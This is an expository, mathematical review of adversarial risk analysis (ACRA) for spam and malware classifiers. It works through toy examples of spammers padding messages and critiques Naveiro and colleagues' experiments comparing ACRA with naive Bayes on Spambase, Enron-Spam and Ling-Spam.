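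The two rules differ mainly in how they treat spam that arrives unaltered. The 2004 rule drops it from the sum whenever the attacker could profitably have disguised it. ACRA instead weights it by the probability that the attacker leaves $x'$ as it is. An attacker might leave a message alone because altering it costs more than the defender thinks, or because they expect it to pass anyway.

### A two-word example

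Take a dictionary with only two words, "offer" and "meeting", and assume again that 40% of mail is spam. "Offer" appears in 80% of spam and 10% of legitimate mail, while "meeting" appears in 10% of spam and 60% of legitimate mail. The words occur independently within each class, which gives these frequencies for original messages:

| Words in the message | Share of spam | Share of legitimate mail | Naive Bayes probability of spam |
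|---|---|---|---|
| offer, meeting | 0.08 | 0.06 | 47% |
| offer | 0.72 | 0.04 | 92% |
| meeting | 0.02 | 0.54 | 2% |
| neither | 0.18 | 0.36 | 25% |

When a message contains both words and the two kinds of error are equally bad, naive Bayes delivers it, since its 47% probability of being spam is just under half.

Now suppose the defender believes that a spammer whose message contains only "offer" adds "meeting" with probability 0.7, and that no spammer ever adds "offer". The message has three possible originals. Spam that already contained both words stays as it is, because there is nothing left to add, and contributes 0.08. Spam that contained only "offer" contributes $0.7\times0.72=0.504$. Spam that contained only "meeting" contributes nothing. The sum is 0.584, and the probability of spam becomes

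$$\frac{0.4\times0.584}{0.4\times0.584+0.6\times0.06}=\frac{0.2336}{0.2696}\approx0.87$$

The same numbers give a probability for each possible history of the message. There is a 75% chance that it is spam that originally said only "offer", a 12% chance that it is spam that always contained both words, and a 13% chance that it is legitimate. The defender can choose a label without deciding which history is true. A discriminative classifier supplies different probabilities and needs a different version of the rule, which averages the classifier's output over the possible originals. Arce and colleagues later generalized the idea so that any conditional distribution of the observed instance given the original can model the attacker.

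A much smaller chance of padding than 70% would also have changed the label. Let $q$ be the probability that spam containing only "offer" gains "meeting". The defender blocks a message with both words when $0.08+0.72q$ exceeds the threshold $t=0.06\times0.6/0.4=0.09$, which happens when $q$ is above about 0.014. Such a small probability is enough partly because naive Bayes was close to undecided, and partly because spam containing only "offer" is nine times as common as spam containing both words, so padding even a small fraction of it adds noticeably to the spam that arrives with both. In the earlier three-word example, where naive Bayes gave only a 40% chance of spam, an attack probability of about 0.010 would have been enough.

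Estimates of 0.1 and 0.9 lead to the same label for the padded message, so a defender who knows little about spammers can use a rough guess.

### Expecting too many attacks

The guess matters more for the message that says only "offer". Naive Bayes puts it at 92% spam. If spammers pad such messages with probability 0.7, only 30% of this spam still arrives in its original form, while legitimate mail containing only "offer" arrives as often as before. The sum is $0.3\times0.72=0.216$ and the probability of spam falls to 78%. As $q$ rises, the two messages change as follows:

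| Attack probability $q$ | Spam probability, "offer, meeting" | Spam probability, "offer" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 92% |
| 0.3 | 77% | 89% |
| 0.7 | 87% | 78% |
| 0.9 | 89% | 55% |
| 0.95 | 89% | 38% |
| 1 | 90% | 0% |

The threshold for "offer" alone is 0.06, so the defender delivers it when $0.72(1-q)$ is below 0.06, that is, when $q$ exceeds about 0.917. A defender who is too sure of being attacked therefore lets unaltered spam through. The 2004 classifier accepts undisguised spam because it is the extreme case, with $q=1$.

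The table also suggests that a defender gains little from so much confidence. Raising $q$ from 0.7 to 0.95 raises the probability for the padded message by only about 3 percentage points but lowers it for the unpadded one by about 40.

How much harm this does depends on what spammers actually do. In the toy example the defender delivers messages with only "meeting" or neither word in any case, because their possible originals are too rare among spam to reach the threshold. The belief about $q$ affects only the two messages that contain "offer", and leads to one of three policies. The last three columns give the share of all mail that each policy labels correctly, depending on how much of the spam that says only "offer" is really padded:

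| Defender's belief | Messages blocked | None padded | 70% padded | All padded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $q$ below 0.014 | "offer" | 86.4% | 66.2% | 57.6% |
| $q$ between 0.014 and 0.917 | both | 86.0% | 86.0% | 86.0% |
| $q$ above 0.917 | "offer, meeting" | 59.6% | 79.8% | 88.4% |

A defender who delivered everything would be right 60% of the time. The defender who expects near-certain padding does slightly worse than that if no spammer pads, and naive Bayes does slightly worse than that if they all do. The defender with an intermediate belief is right 86% of the time whatever the spammers do. That is 0.4 percentage points below naive Bayes when no spammer pads, and 2.4 points below the defender who expects padding when they all do.

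That seems a good trade, especially because spammers can react. If the defender blocks only padded messages, a spammer who notices can stop padding, and the belief behind the policy would then be false. Naveiro and colleagues suggest extending ACRA to repeated encounters so that the defender can learn about the attacker, but they don't develop the idea.

The same mechanism can help the defender. In the toy example, 4% of legitimate messages contain "offer" and not "meeting". Naive Bayes blocks all of them, but a defender who is confident that spammers pad their messages delivers them. Naveiro and colleagues, like Dalvi and colleagues before them, use this to explain why the attacker-aware classifier blocks less legitimate mail than naive Bayes. Naveiro and colleagues' simulated spammer is penalized so little for adding a word that spam rarely arrives unaltered.

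As in 2004, though, the attacker-aware classifier labels only mail that the simulated spammer had a chance to alter, so the tests can't show how much its performance suffers when it expects an attack and none occurs.

### When blocking real mail is worse

So far both kinds of error have been equally bad. Naveiro and colleagues also try settings in which a correct label is worth 1, missed spam costs 1, and blocking a legitimate message costs 2, 5 or 10. These settings multiply the threshold $t$ by 1.5, 3 and 5.5. Applied to the two-word example, they give:

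| Cost of blocking legitimate mail | Block "offer, meeting" if $q$ is above | Block "offer" if $q$ is below |
|---|---|---|
| equal errors | 0.014 | 0.917 |
| 2 | 0.076 | 0.875 |
| 5 | 0.264 | 0.750 |
| 10 | 0.576 | 0.542 |

As the cost rises, a narrower range of beliefs leads the defender to block both messages, and at a cost of 10 no belief does. A defender with $q=0.7$ then blocks only the padded message, one with $q=0.3$ blocks only the unpadded one, and one with $q=0.56$ delivers both.

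This happens because 80% of spam contains "offer", and padding only changes how that spam is divided between the two forms. When losing real mail counts 10 times as much as missing spam, the two thresholds are 0.495 and 0.33. These add up to more than 0.80, so the sums can't both be above their thresholds. When the two errors count equally, almost any guess at the attack probability catches both messages, but with the weighting of 10, a moderate change in the guess can reverse both labels. A rough guess is therefore much less adequate for a defender who puts a high priority on not losing real mail.

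### When attackers alter innocent mail too

The rule has a single term for legitimate mail because the attacker leaves such mail alone. If that assumption fails, Naveiro and colleagues replace $p(x'\mid -)$ with a sum like the one for spam:

$$\sum_{x\in\mathcal X'}p_A(x'\mid x,-)\,p(x\mid -)$$

Suppose a saboteur wants a company's filter to discard legitimate mail, and adds "offer" to a fraction $s$ of the legitimate messages that contain only "meeting". Messages with only "meeting" make up 54% of legitimate mail, so the share of legitimate mail that arrives with both words rises from 0.06 to $0.06+0.54s$. If $s=0.1$ and spammers still pad with probability 0.7, the probability that a message with both words is spam falls from 87% to 77%. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the defender should start delivering these messages once $s$ exceeds about 0.61.

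The algebra changes little, but the defender now has to solve a second attacker problem and separately estimate what a saboteur gains by having innocent mail blocked. The threshold $t$ also now depends on the attacker, so a mistake about the saboteur can change the label as easily as a mistake about the spammer. In 2020, Gallego and colleagues still listed attacks on legitimate instances as future work.

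### More than two classes

A malware analyst may want to know whether a file is a trojan, adware or a virus, as well as whether it is harmful. Naveiro Flores extends the rule to $k$ classes, of which the first $l$ are malicious:

$$\hat y^{*}(x')=\arg\max_{\hat y}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{l}u(\hat y,y_i)\,p(y_i)\sum_{x\in\mathcal X'}p_A(x'\mid x,y_i)\,p(x\mid y_i)+\sum_{i=l+1}^{k}u(\hat y,y_i)\,p(y_i)\,p(x'\mid y_i)\Big]$$

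Each malicious class has its own sum over originals and its own attack probabilities, since a trojan writer may have more to gain from a disguise than an adware writer. Each innocent class still has a single term. With more than two labels, the defender compares the expected utility of every label instead of checking one threshold.

Engineers often handle several classes by training a two-class classifier for each one to distinguish it from the rest. Naveiro and colleagues warn against combining this shortcut with ACRA because an attacker could easily exploit it.

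## Modelling what the attacker wants and believes

The ACRA rule needs attack probabilities, which the defender can't learn from clean mail. Guessing them directly would be laborious, because the defender would have to assign probabilities to 45 options for a single original with ten dictionary words, then repeat this for every other possible original. Naveiro and colleagues instead have the defender solve the spammer's decision problem many times, with different guesses each time about what the spammer wants and believes.

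### The attacker's decision

A spammer with a message $x$ chooses one alteration $a$ from the available set $\mathcal A(x)$, which includes leaving the message alone. Let $p_a$ be the chance, in the spammer's opinion, that the filter catches the message after alteration $a$, and let $u_A(\hat y,+,a)$ be what the spammer gets if the defender then labels it $\hat y$. The spammer picks

$$a^*(x)=\arg\max_{a\in\mathcal A(x)}\big[\,p_a\,u_A(+,+,a)+(1-p_a)\,u_A(-,+,a)\,\big]$$

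The spammer may be unsure of $p_a$, but only its average affects the expected utility, so $p_a$ stands for that average. In the 2004 game the spammer knew the filter and $p_a$ was always 0 or 1.

Naveiro and colleagues set the spammer's utility to $\exp(\rho(Y-B))$ with $\rho>0$, where $Y$ is a gain that is positive if the message gets through and negative if the filter catches it, and $B$ is the cost of the alteration. This utility rises more steeply as $Y-B$ grows, so it describes someone who likes risk. With $\rho=0.5$, the spammer would turn down a certain gain of 3.6 for a coin toss between winning 5 and losing 5. They assume this strong taste for risk without giving evidence about spammers.

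### One spammer's choice

Suppose that getting through is worth 5, getting caught costs 5, adding a word costs 0.5 and $\rho=0.5$. The four possible outcomes then have these utilities:

| | Message gets through | Filter catches it |
|---|---|---|
| No word added | 12.18 | 0.08 |
| One word added | 9.49 | 0.06 |

If the spammer expects the filter to catch the unaltered message 90% of the time, sending it has an expected utility of $0.1\times12.18+0.9\times0.08=1.29$. Adding a word that lowers detection to 80% gives 1.95, so the spammer adds it. The two options would be equally good if the word lowered detection only to about 87%.

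Since the utility of getting caught is almost zero, the cost of adding a word roughly multiplies the spammer's expected utility by $e^{-0.25}$, or 0.78. To be worth adding, a word has to raise the chance of getting through by about 28%, for example from 10% to 13% or from 50% to 64%. If a message already has more than a 78% chance of getting through, no word can raise that chance enough to be worth adding. A risk-neutral spammer would require an increase of 5 percentage points whatever the starting chance, so the assumed taste for risk makes the spammer more willing to pad messages that are unlikely to get through and less willing to pad those with better chances.

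This is why attackers in the model rarely send blatant spam unaltered. Such spam has a small chance of getting through, and a well-chosen word easily raises that chance by more than 28%. The difference in utility between success and failure is 10, enough to offset the penalty for 20 words.

### Simulating many spammers

The defender doesn't know any of these numbers, so each one becomes a random variable. In the spam example Naveiro and colleagues use the following:

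| Unknown | Distribution | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Gain if the message gets through | gamma | mean 5, variance 0.01 |
| Loss if the filter catches it | gamma | mean 5, variance 0.01 |
| Cost of an added word | uniform | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Appetite for risk, $\rho$ | uniform | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Belief that the filter will catch the message | beta | mean $r$, variance set by $k$ |

They choose gamma distributions because these can take many shapes and need only a guess at the mean and a guess at the spread. A mean of 5 and a variance of 0.01 require a shape of 2,500 and a rate of 500. (The paper prints 0.002, which is the reciprocal of the rate.)

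With capital letters for the random versions, the spammer's best choice is itself random:

$$A^*(x)=\arg\max_{a\in\mathcal A(x)}\big[\,P_a\,U_A(+,+,a)+(1-P_a)\,U_A(-,+,a)\,\big]$$

The attack probability is the probability that $A^*(x)$ turns $x$ into $x'$. There is no convenient formula for it, so the defender draws $K$ imaginary spammers from the distributions, solves each one's problem, and counts:

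$$\hat p_A(x'\mid x,+)=\frac{\text{number of simulated spammers who turn } x \text{ into } x'}{K}$$

As $K$ grows, this estimate converges to the true value under the model. With $K=1000$, which Naveiro and colleagues use in some of their tests, an estimate of 0.67 has a standard error of about 0.015. The defender can use a smaller $K$ to save time, but then some alterations may never come up in the simulation and so get a probability of zero. To avoid this, Naveiro and colleagues suggest adding 1 to every count and dividing by $K$ plus the number of options.

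That correction could change the label by itself. In the two-word example, a spammer whose message contains only "offer" has two options, and an attack probability of 0.014 is enough to make the defender block "offer, meeting". With $K=50$, the correction would give an alteration that no simulated spammer chose a probability of $1/52$, or 0.019, which is above 0.014.

The distributions for preferences matter little. For the spammer who faces 90% detection, the break-even point stays between about 86% and 88% even under the most extreme combinations of $\rho$ and word cost, and varying the gains and losses with a standard deviation of 0.1 barely moves it. Simulated spammers make different choices almost entirely because they hold different beliefs about the filter.

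This is true only if each simulated spammer has a single $\rho$. The paper's pseudocode draws $\rho$ inside the loop over alterations, which, read literally, gives the same spammer a different appetite for risk for each word. The utility of getting an unaltered message through is 7 when $\rho=0.4$ and 20 when $\rho=0.6$, so spammers would often pick a word just because it came with a high $\rho$. Drawing the preferences once per spammer avoids this problem.

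### The tuning parameter k

For each alteration, the defender describes the spammer's belief $P_a$ with a beta distribution, which covers the range from 0 to 1. Its mean $r$ is the defender's best guess at the belief. Given a variance $v$, its two parameters are

$$\delta_1=r^2\Big(\frac{1-r}{v}-\frac1r\Big),\qquad \delta_2=\delta_1\Big(\frac1r-1\Big)$$

If $v$ is too large, the distribution piles up near 0 and 1, which would mean that the spammer is probably almost certain of success or almost certain of failure. Naveiro and colleagues think this makes no sense here, and cap the variance at

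$$\Delta=\min\Big\{\frac{r^2(1-r)}{1+r},\ \frac{r(1-r)^2}{2-r}\Big\}$$

The cap keeps $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ from falling below 1, which rules out the double peak. They describe it as keeping the density concave, but at small variances the curve is bell-shaped, so it is not concave in its tails.

The defender then chooses $k$ between 0 and 1 and sets $v=k\Delta$. A larger $k$ represents more uncertainty about what spammers believe. Because $\Delta$ depends on $r$, the same $k$ represents more uncertainty for some messages than for others. At $k=0.1$, for example, the standard deviation is 0.09 for a message with $r=0.5$ and 0.03 for one with $r=0.9$.

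In the two-word example, the heuristic that Naveiro and colleagues use for $r$ gives 0.94 for "offer" and 0.90 for "offer, meeting". A spammer with exactly those beliefs would add "meeting", because it raises the chance of getting through from 6% to 10%. With the preferences fixed at their central values, the share of simulated spammers who add it is:

| $k$ | Attack probability |
|---|---|
| close to 0 | 100% |
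| 0.01 | 92% |
| 0.1 | 67% |
| 1 | 55% |

As $k$ approaches 0, the defender becomes certain of the attack and applies the 2004 rule. At $k=0.01$ the attack probability is already right at 0.917, the limit above which the defender starts to deliver messages containing only the word "offer". A slightly larger $k$, which means a little more doubt, keeps the probability well below that limit and avoids the mistake. In Naveiro and colleagues' tests, accuracy nevertheless fell as $k$ rose, but there the defender's central guesses about the spammer were correct.

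With a larger dictionary, $k$ has a side effect. The simulation draws the belief about each alteration independently, so a spammer with many words to choose from will nearly always find one that seems, by chance, to work well. Suppose a message has $r=0.9$ and there are 44 words that could be added, none of which changes $r$. Roughly 85% of simulated spammers still add a word at $k=0.1$, and about 94% do at $k=1$. Unaltered spam is therefore rare in the model partly as an artefact of the independent draws. A defender could reduce this effect by making each spammer's errors similar across words, since someone who overestimates the filter on one version of a message probably does so on the others.

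### Beliefs about beliefs

The hardest number to justify is $r$. A spammer's opinion about the filter should depend on how the filter works, and a filter that uses ACRA depends on what the defender expects spammers to do. To derive $P_a$ properly, the defender would have to model the spammer's opinion of every term in the ACRA rule. Most of these terms are ordinary quantities, such as the share of spam, the word frequencies and the defender's utilities, but one is the defender's estimate of the attack probability. Modelling the spammer's opinion of that estimate takes another layer of the same reasoning, which contains another attack probability, and so on.

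In the two-word example, naive Bayes delivers "offer, meeting" and blocks "offer", so a spammer who expects naive Bayes adds "meeting". A defender who is sure of this blocks "offer, meeting" and delivers "offer". A spammer who foresees that sends "offer" unchanged, and a defender who foresees that goes back to naive Bayes. Each extra layer of reasoning switches the attack probability between 1 and 0, which brings the defender no closer to the right answer.

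The Madrid group ends the regress with a non-informative distribution, and Banks and colleagues give two reasons for doing this after only a few levels. Each extra level requires three more assessments: what the attacker thinks the defender wants, how likely the attacker thinks the defender considers each outcome, and what the attacker thinks the defender expects the attacker to do. They also cite experiments in which people rarely reasoned beyond the second level, except in highly structured games such as chess. The experimental evidence seems weak for spam, because a spammer with a test account can send twenty versions of a message, see which ones arrive, and may find by trial and error the response that would otherwise take several levels of reasoning.

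A non-informative distribution isn't neutral either. Suppose the defender stops at once and treats every value of $P_a$ from 0 to 1 as equally likely, independently for each alteration. A spammer with only one word available then adds it 39% of the time, while a spammer with 44 words available adds one of them 76% of the time, only because there are more words to choose from.

A better argument for stopping early is that the label often doesn't depend on where the defender stops. When both errors are equally bad, the defender in the two-word example blocks both messages at any attack probability between 0.014 and 0.917. Complete ignorance (0.39), a forecast with $k=0.1$ (0.67), and an even split between spammers who pad and spammers who don't therefore all give the same result. Banks and colleagues allow for such mixtures of opponents. In their example, an analyst assigns a probability of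 one third each to an opponent who seeks an equilibrium, one who doesn't think strategically, and one who reasons one level ahead.

This argument fails when the loss from blocking legitimate mail is 10. The defender then blocks only "offer" if the attack probability is 0.39, and only "offer, meeting" if it is 0.67. Both labels depend on the stopping point, and there is no good reason to prefer one stopping point over the other.

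### The heuristic for r

Naveiro and colleagues don't work through the levels in their spam example. They set $r$ to a rough probability that a message $z$ is spam, given that somebody may have altered it:

$$r(z)=\frac{p(+)\sum_{x}p(x\mid +)}{p(+)\sum_{x}p(x\mid +)+p(-)\,p(z\mid -)}$$

The sum runs over all the originals that could have become $z$, including $z$ itself. For "offer, meeting" it is $0.08+0.72+0.02=0.82$, which gives $r=0.328/0.364=0.90$.

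This is the ACRA calculation with every attack probability set to 1, which avoids the regress that comes from estimating those probabilities. But a spammer can turn a given original into only one message at a time, while the heuristic assumes that it becomes every message it could. In the two-word example, the sums for the four possible messages add up to 2.1, although the frequencies of the spam they describe add up to 1. With 54 words, the heuristic counts a spam message 45 times if it contains ten of the words. It therefore tends to overstate how suspicious messages look to the defender.

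The probability that a message is spam also differs from the probability that the filter blocks it. If both errors are equally bad, an ACRA filter blocks all messages that have a 90% probability of being spam, not 90% of them. A spammer who knew this and accepted the figures of 94% for "offer" and 90% for "offer, meeting" would expect both messages to be blocked and wouldn't bother adding "meeting". The heuristic also ignores the defender's utilities, which affect the blocking threshold. A defender who assigns a utility of −10 to blocking legitimate mail only blocks messages whose probability of being spam is above about 85%.

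One could defend $r$ as describing a spammer who has a rough sense of what looks suspicious but doesn't know the filter's threshold, and such spammers probably exist. However, the heuristic gives them the defender's own word frequencies, so the method still assumes some of the common knowledge it was meant to avoid. Only $k$ allows for spammers seeing things differently from the defender.

Gallego and colleagues calculate the mean differently for their malware classifier, which has several classes and so needs a different attacker model. They average the classifier's output over the instances near $z$, with weights that add up to 1, which removes the multiple counting. In the two-word example, putting equal weight on the instances that differ from $z$ by one word gives 36% for "offer" and 47% for "offer, meeting". A spammer with these beliefs would leave "offer" alone, whereas the original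 heuristic predicts the opposite. The example is an unfair test because changing one word changes half the message, while an instance with 76 features closely resembles its neighbours. Still, a defender should try both heuristics and look closely at any message whose label depends on which one is used.

### Where the numbers could come from

Rios Insua and colleagues recommend starting with the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The defender can establish some of this through a security assessment of its own system, by finding out which parts an outsider can access, but the attacker's goals are harder to establish.

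An analyst who has dealt with spammers might be able to estimate a typical gain and its spread, which is enough to specify a gamma distribution. Gallego and colleagues scale the utilities to lie between 0 and 1 and give them beta distributions. If the expert can only rank the utilities, for instance by saying that attackers gain more from disguising a trojan than from disguising adware, the defender can draw values freely and discard those that violate the ranking. For the exponential utility, the defender also has to fix a scale before asking the expert for values, because doubling all gains and costs and halving $\rho$ leaves every decision unchanged. Without a fixed scale, separate estimates of the gains, costs and $\rho$ mean little.

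Gomez, Rios and colleagues (2024) tested how well people do this in *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition*, with 96 participants in a laboratory in Spain in April 2019. The participants forecast three decisions, such as whether Theresa May, then the British prime minister, would call an election within 30 days. They first gave a probability directly. They then estimated the chance of winning that May would require before calling an election, and her actual chance of winning. The adversarial risk analysis forecast is the probability that the actual chance exceeds the required one, with more uncertainty for participants who said they knew little about the subject.

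These forecasts were more accurate on average than the direct ones. A version without uncertainty, which predicted an election with certainty whenever the estimated chance exceeded the required one, did worse than the direct forecasts. This supports using random utilities and beliefs rather than the zeros and ones of the 2004 model. But about half of each method's forecasts scored worse than an answer of 50% would have. Two simpler formulas did about as well as adversarial risk analysis, and one of them divides the actual chance by the sum of the two chances. All three mostly helped the worst forecasters and tended to harm the best. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from moderating overconfident forecasts rather than from understanding the decision maker better. May was also not trying to deceive the participants, whereas a spammer has good reason to conceal their plans.

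Gomez and colleagues got better results by keeping only the participants whose answers were consistent on all three questions and averaging their forecasts. This lowered the error score to 0.194, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%. A company that asks several security analysts about spammers could do the same.

**Past attacks.** If the defender has records of what attackers did before, they can replace some of the guesswork. Banks and colleagues describe a simple method for an attacker who doesn't reason about the defender. The defender gives each action $i$ a starting weight $\alpha_i$, adds the number of times $x_i$ that the attacker chose it, and divides by the total:

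$$\pi(a_i)=\frac{\alpha_i+x_i}{\sum_j(\alpha_j+x_j)}$$

Suppose the defender starts with a weight of 1 each for padding and not padding, and then learns that spammers padded 30 out of 40 messages. The estimated probability of padding is $31/42$, or 0.74. But a spam filter has access only to the message that arrives, so to know that "meeting" was padding, someone has to find the original, perhaps in an earlier campaign by the same sender. A few dozen such cases could be enough if the label is the same across a wide range of attack probabilities.

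The defender can also learn which kind of attacker they face through repeated play. In the approach Rios Insua and colleagues describe, the defender starts with probabilities for several models of the opponent and gives more weight to a model each time it accounts for what the opponent did. This would suit spammers who change tactics, and the defender could start with a mixture of models instead of choosing one level of reasoning. But the same problem with unseen originals would remain, because the defender has to infer what the spammer did from the altered message.

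### Are the priors arbitrary?

A critic could object that a defender can get almost any forecast by choosing suitable priors. Banks and colleagues, who mention criticism of the Bayesian approach to games from the game theorists Harsanyi and Roger Myerson, reply that the early proposals did allow this, because they called for probabilities about the opponent without explaining how to arrive at them. Adversarial risk analysis breaks the forecast down into utilities and beliefs that the analyst can discuss one at a time. Banks and colleagues add that game theorists need the same inputs and usually treat their estimates as exact, even though the solutions are often sensitive to them.

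The second part of the reply is stronger, because assuming a range around 5 for what a delivered message is worth to a spammer is more defensible than assuming exactly 5. Breaking the forecast down makes the assumptions visible but doesn't supply evidence for them. In the spam example, the gamma distributions give the gain a standard deviation of only 2% of its mean, and nobody knows spammers' income that precisely.

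Another defence of adversarial risk analysis is that it takes less work. According to *Insider threat modeling* (2019), it needs $n-1$ probability distributions for a simultaneous game with $n$ players, while Bayesian game theory needs $n(n-1)$. With one defender and one attacker, this is one distribution against two. But ACRA builds that one distribution, the forecast of the attacker's action, from two gamma distributions, two uniform distributions and a separate beta distribution for each possible alteration.

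The priors are easiest to accept when changing them doesn't change the labels. If the labels do change, the defender has to find better evidence about attackers or accept that the label is a guess. Arce and colleagues put distributions directly on the parameters of known attack algorithms, so the defender doesn't have to specify what an attacker gains or believes. The defender still has to choose which attacks to include and how likely each one is.

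## Spam tests against naive Bayes and a game-theoretic classifier

Experiments can help measure how much harm rough priors do. In 2019 Naveiro and colleagues tested ACRA on what they called a simplified spam filtering problem, comparing it first with naive Bayes and then with a version of ACRA that treats the spammer's beliefs as known. ACRA did very well. But the simulated spammer behaved almost exactly as the defender expected, so the results are little evidence of how ACRA would cope with real spammers.

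### How the tests worked

The tests again used Spambase, the same collection of 4,601 messages and 54 words. In each of 100 runs, Naveiro and colleagues trained naive Bayes on a random 75% of the messages and kept the rest for testing. Each test set had about 1,150 messages, of which about 453 were spam. They averaged the results over all runs.

ACRA took its class shares and word frequencies from the trained naive Bayes model it was compared with, so the two classifiers differed only in ACRA's added model of the spammer.

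The simulated spammer could add at most one word to each spam message in the test set (1-GWI). Naveiro Flores, whose thesis covers the same tests, lists the spammer's settings: a gain of 5 if the message gets through, a loss of 5 if the filter catches it, a loss of 0.5 for adding a word, and a risk preference of $\rho=0.5$. Both classifiers then labelled the same altered mail.

Naveiro and colleagues gave the defender the same four utility functions as before. One penalized both kinds of error equally, and the other three set the penalty for blocking a legitimate message at 2, 5 or 10. They also varied $k$, the defender's uncertainty about the spammer's beliefs, from 0.01 to 0.9, and simulated 1,000 spammers to estimate each attack probability.

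### Results with one added word

The averages below are for $k=0.1$, with both kinds of error treated as equally bad. The figures for clean mail come from Rios Insua and colleagues.

| Classifier | Test mail | Accuracy | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| naive Bayes | clean | 0.886 | 0.068 (misprinted as 0.680) | 0.19 |
| naive Bayes | attacked | 0.761 | 0.068 (misprinted as 0.680) | 0.50 |
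| ACRA | attacked | 0.919 | 0.019 | 0.177 |

The printed rate of 0.680 is the misprint mentioned earlier. Since spam makes up 39.4% of the collection, the reported accuracies imply a rate of 0.065 in the first row and 0.069 in the second. A later test on the same collection gives a rate of 0.066 for naive Bayes.

In a test set of 1,150 messages, naive Bayes makes about 133 errors on clean mail, missing 86 spam messages and blocking 47 legitimate ones. Under attack it misses 227 and still blocks 47. ACRA misses 80 and blocks 13, for a total of 93 errors.

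ACRA's false negative rate also varied much less between splits, with a standard deviation of 0.022 compared with 0.25 for naive Bayes under attack. With 453 spam messages, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.022.

ACRA outperformed naive Bayes under all four utility functions. In Naveiro Flores's chart for a penalty of −10, naive Bayes earns an average utility of roughly 0.1 to 0.4 per message on attacked mail, while ACRA earns roughly 0.5 to 0.8. Naive Bayes on clean mail also falls roughly within 0.5 to 0.8, but below ACRA on attacked mail.

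ACRA's accuracy was above 0.9 overall, but as $k$ rose, accuracy fell and both error rates grew. Because the defender's best guess was exactly right, extra doubt could only hurt, so a defender can't use this part of the experiment to decide how much doubt to have about a real spammer.

### Why ACRA beat naive Bayes on clean mail

Surprisingly, ACRA makes about 40 fewer errors on attacked mail than naive Bayes makes on clean mail. About 34 of those 40 are legitimate messages that naive Bayes blocks and ACRA delivers.

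Naveiro and colleagues attribute this to the spammer's incentives, as in the toy examples. The simulated spammer hardly ever sends spam unaltered, so ACRA delivers legitimate messages that look like typical unaltered spam.

Tampering can make mail easier to sort because the spammer alters only spam. If the defender knows how the spammer alters it, the lack of an expected alteration is evidence that a message is legitimate. Tampering couldn't help if someone altered all mail by the same rule, because the altered message would carry no more information about the label than the original did. Even without this effect, the performance of naive Bayes on clean mail isn't an upper limit, since naive Bayes wrongly assumes that words occur independently.

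Goodfellow and colleagues, who worked on a different kind of classifier, suggested that taking an adversary into account acts like a regulariser, which keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. Naveiro and colleagues also mention this suggestion, but it seems a weaker explanation for ACRA, which does not change the trained model. The spammer's incentives also explain why most of the improvement is in false positives.

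### ACRA was never scored on clean mail

Naveiro and colleagues write that ACRA outperforms naive Bayes "both in tainted and untainted data". This wording could mislead, because they tested ACRA only on the attacked test set and report a score on clean mail only for naive Bayes.

Part of the missing result can be inferred because the spammer doesn't alter legitimate mail. Without an attack, ACRA's false positive rate would still be 0.019. Its accuracy would at least match the 0.886 of naive Bayes if it missed no more than 26% of the unaltered spam, compared with the 19% that naive Bayes misses.

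It is unclear whether ACRA would stay under 26%. A classifier gives the same label to every message with the same features, so ACRA also lets through any unaltered spam that shares its features with one of the 34 legitimate messages that naive Bayes blocked and ACRA accepts. Naive Bayes blocked those messages because their features are relatively common in unaltered spam, which suggests that the loss could be substantial. The "offer" and "meeting" example showed the same effect on a small scale.

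This is a serious gap, because some real spammers surely don't pad their messages. Filling it would have required only one more run of the same classifier on mail already in the test set.

### Two added words and two more collections

Naveiro and colleagues then let the spammer insert up to two words (2-GWI) and tested on two more collections, Enron-Spam and the Ling-Spam collection that Dalvi and colleagues had used in 2004. To save time, ACRA used a random sample of half the possible originals.

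| Collection | Classifier | Accuracy | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase | naive Bayes | 0.724 | 0.066 | 0.601 |
| Spambase | ACRA | 0.904 | 0.037 | 0.187 |
| Enron-Spam | naive Bayes | 0.534 | 0.283 | 1.000 |
| Enron-Spam | ACRA | 0.824 | 0.132 | 0.305 |
| Ling-Spam | naive Bayes | 0.800 | 0.040 | 1.000 |
| Ling-Spam | ACRA | 0.958 | 0.039 | 0.057 |

On Enron-Spam and Ling-Spam, naive Bayes missed every spam message in all 100 splits. The error rates imply that spam makes up about 25% of the test mail in Enron-Spam and 17% in Ling-Spam. Delivering every message would therefore be about 75% accurate on Enron-Spam and 83% accurate on Ling-Spam, better than naive Bayes under attack on either collection. ACRA was more accurate than delivering everything by about 8 percentage points on Enron-Spam and 12 on Ling-Spam.

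The table gives a standard deviation of 0.022 for the false negative rate of naive Bayes on Spambase, which looks like another misprint. The accuracy in the same row has a standard deviation of 0.088. Since 39.4% of the messages are spam, the false negative rate would have to vary by about 0.22 to cause that much variation in accuracy. So the damage from the two-word attack varied between splits about as much as the damage from the one-word attack.

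ACRA's performance depends heavily on the underlying model. On Enron-Spam, naive Bayes blocks 28% of legitimate mail, an error the spammer does not cause. ACRA reduces this to 13%, but a filter that blocks that much legitimate mail is still useless for most purposes.

On Spambase, ACRA under attack is more accurate than naive Bayes on clean mail, by 0.904 to 0.886. Naveiro and colleagues give no clean scores for the other two collections, but the false positive rates limit how accurate naive Bayes could be. On Enron-Spam, its accuracy on clean mail would be at most 0.79 even if it caught all the spam, which is below ACRA's 0.824 under attack. On Ling-Spam, if naive Bayes missed fewer than about 5% of the spam, it would be more accurate on clean mail than ACRA is under attack. ACRA also blocks almost exactly as much legitimate mail as naive Bayes does on Ling-Spam, so the large drop in false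 positives on Spambase is not a general effect.

### Which filter was the spammer trying to fool?

A simulated attack depends on what the spammer thinks the filter will do. Naveiro and colleagues describe a worst-case adversary who "knows the true value" of the probability that the defender labels a message as spam. They don't say whether this value comes from naive Bayes, ACRA, or the heuristic $r$ with which the defender models the spammer's beliefs.

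Naveiro and colleagues point out that the naive Bayes scores don't depend on $k$, so the attack can't be aimed at ACRA's actual labels. Those labels depend on $k$, and an attack aimed at them would produce different altered mail for each value, which would change the naive Bayes scores too.

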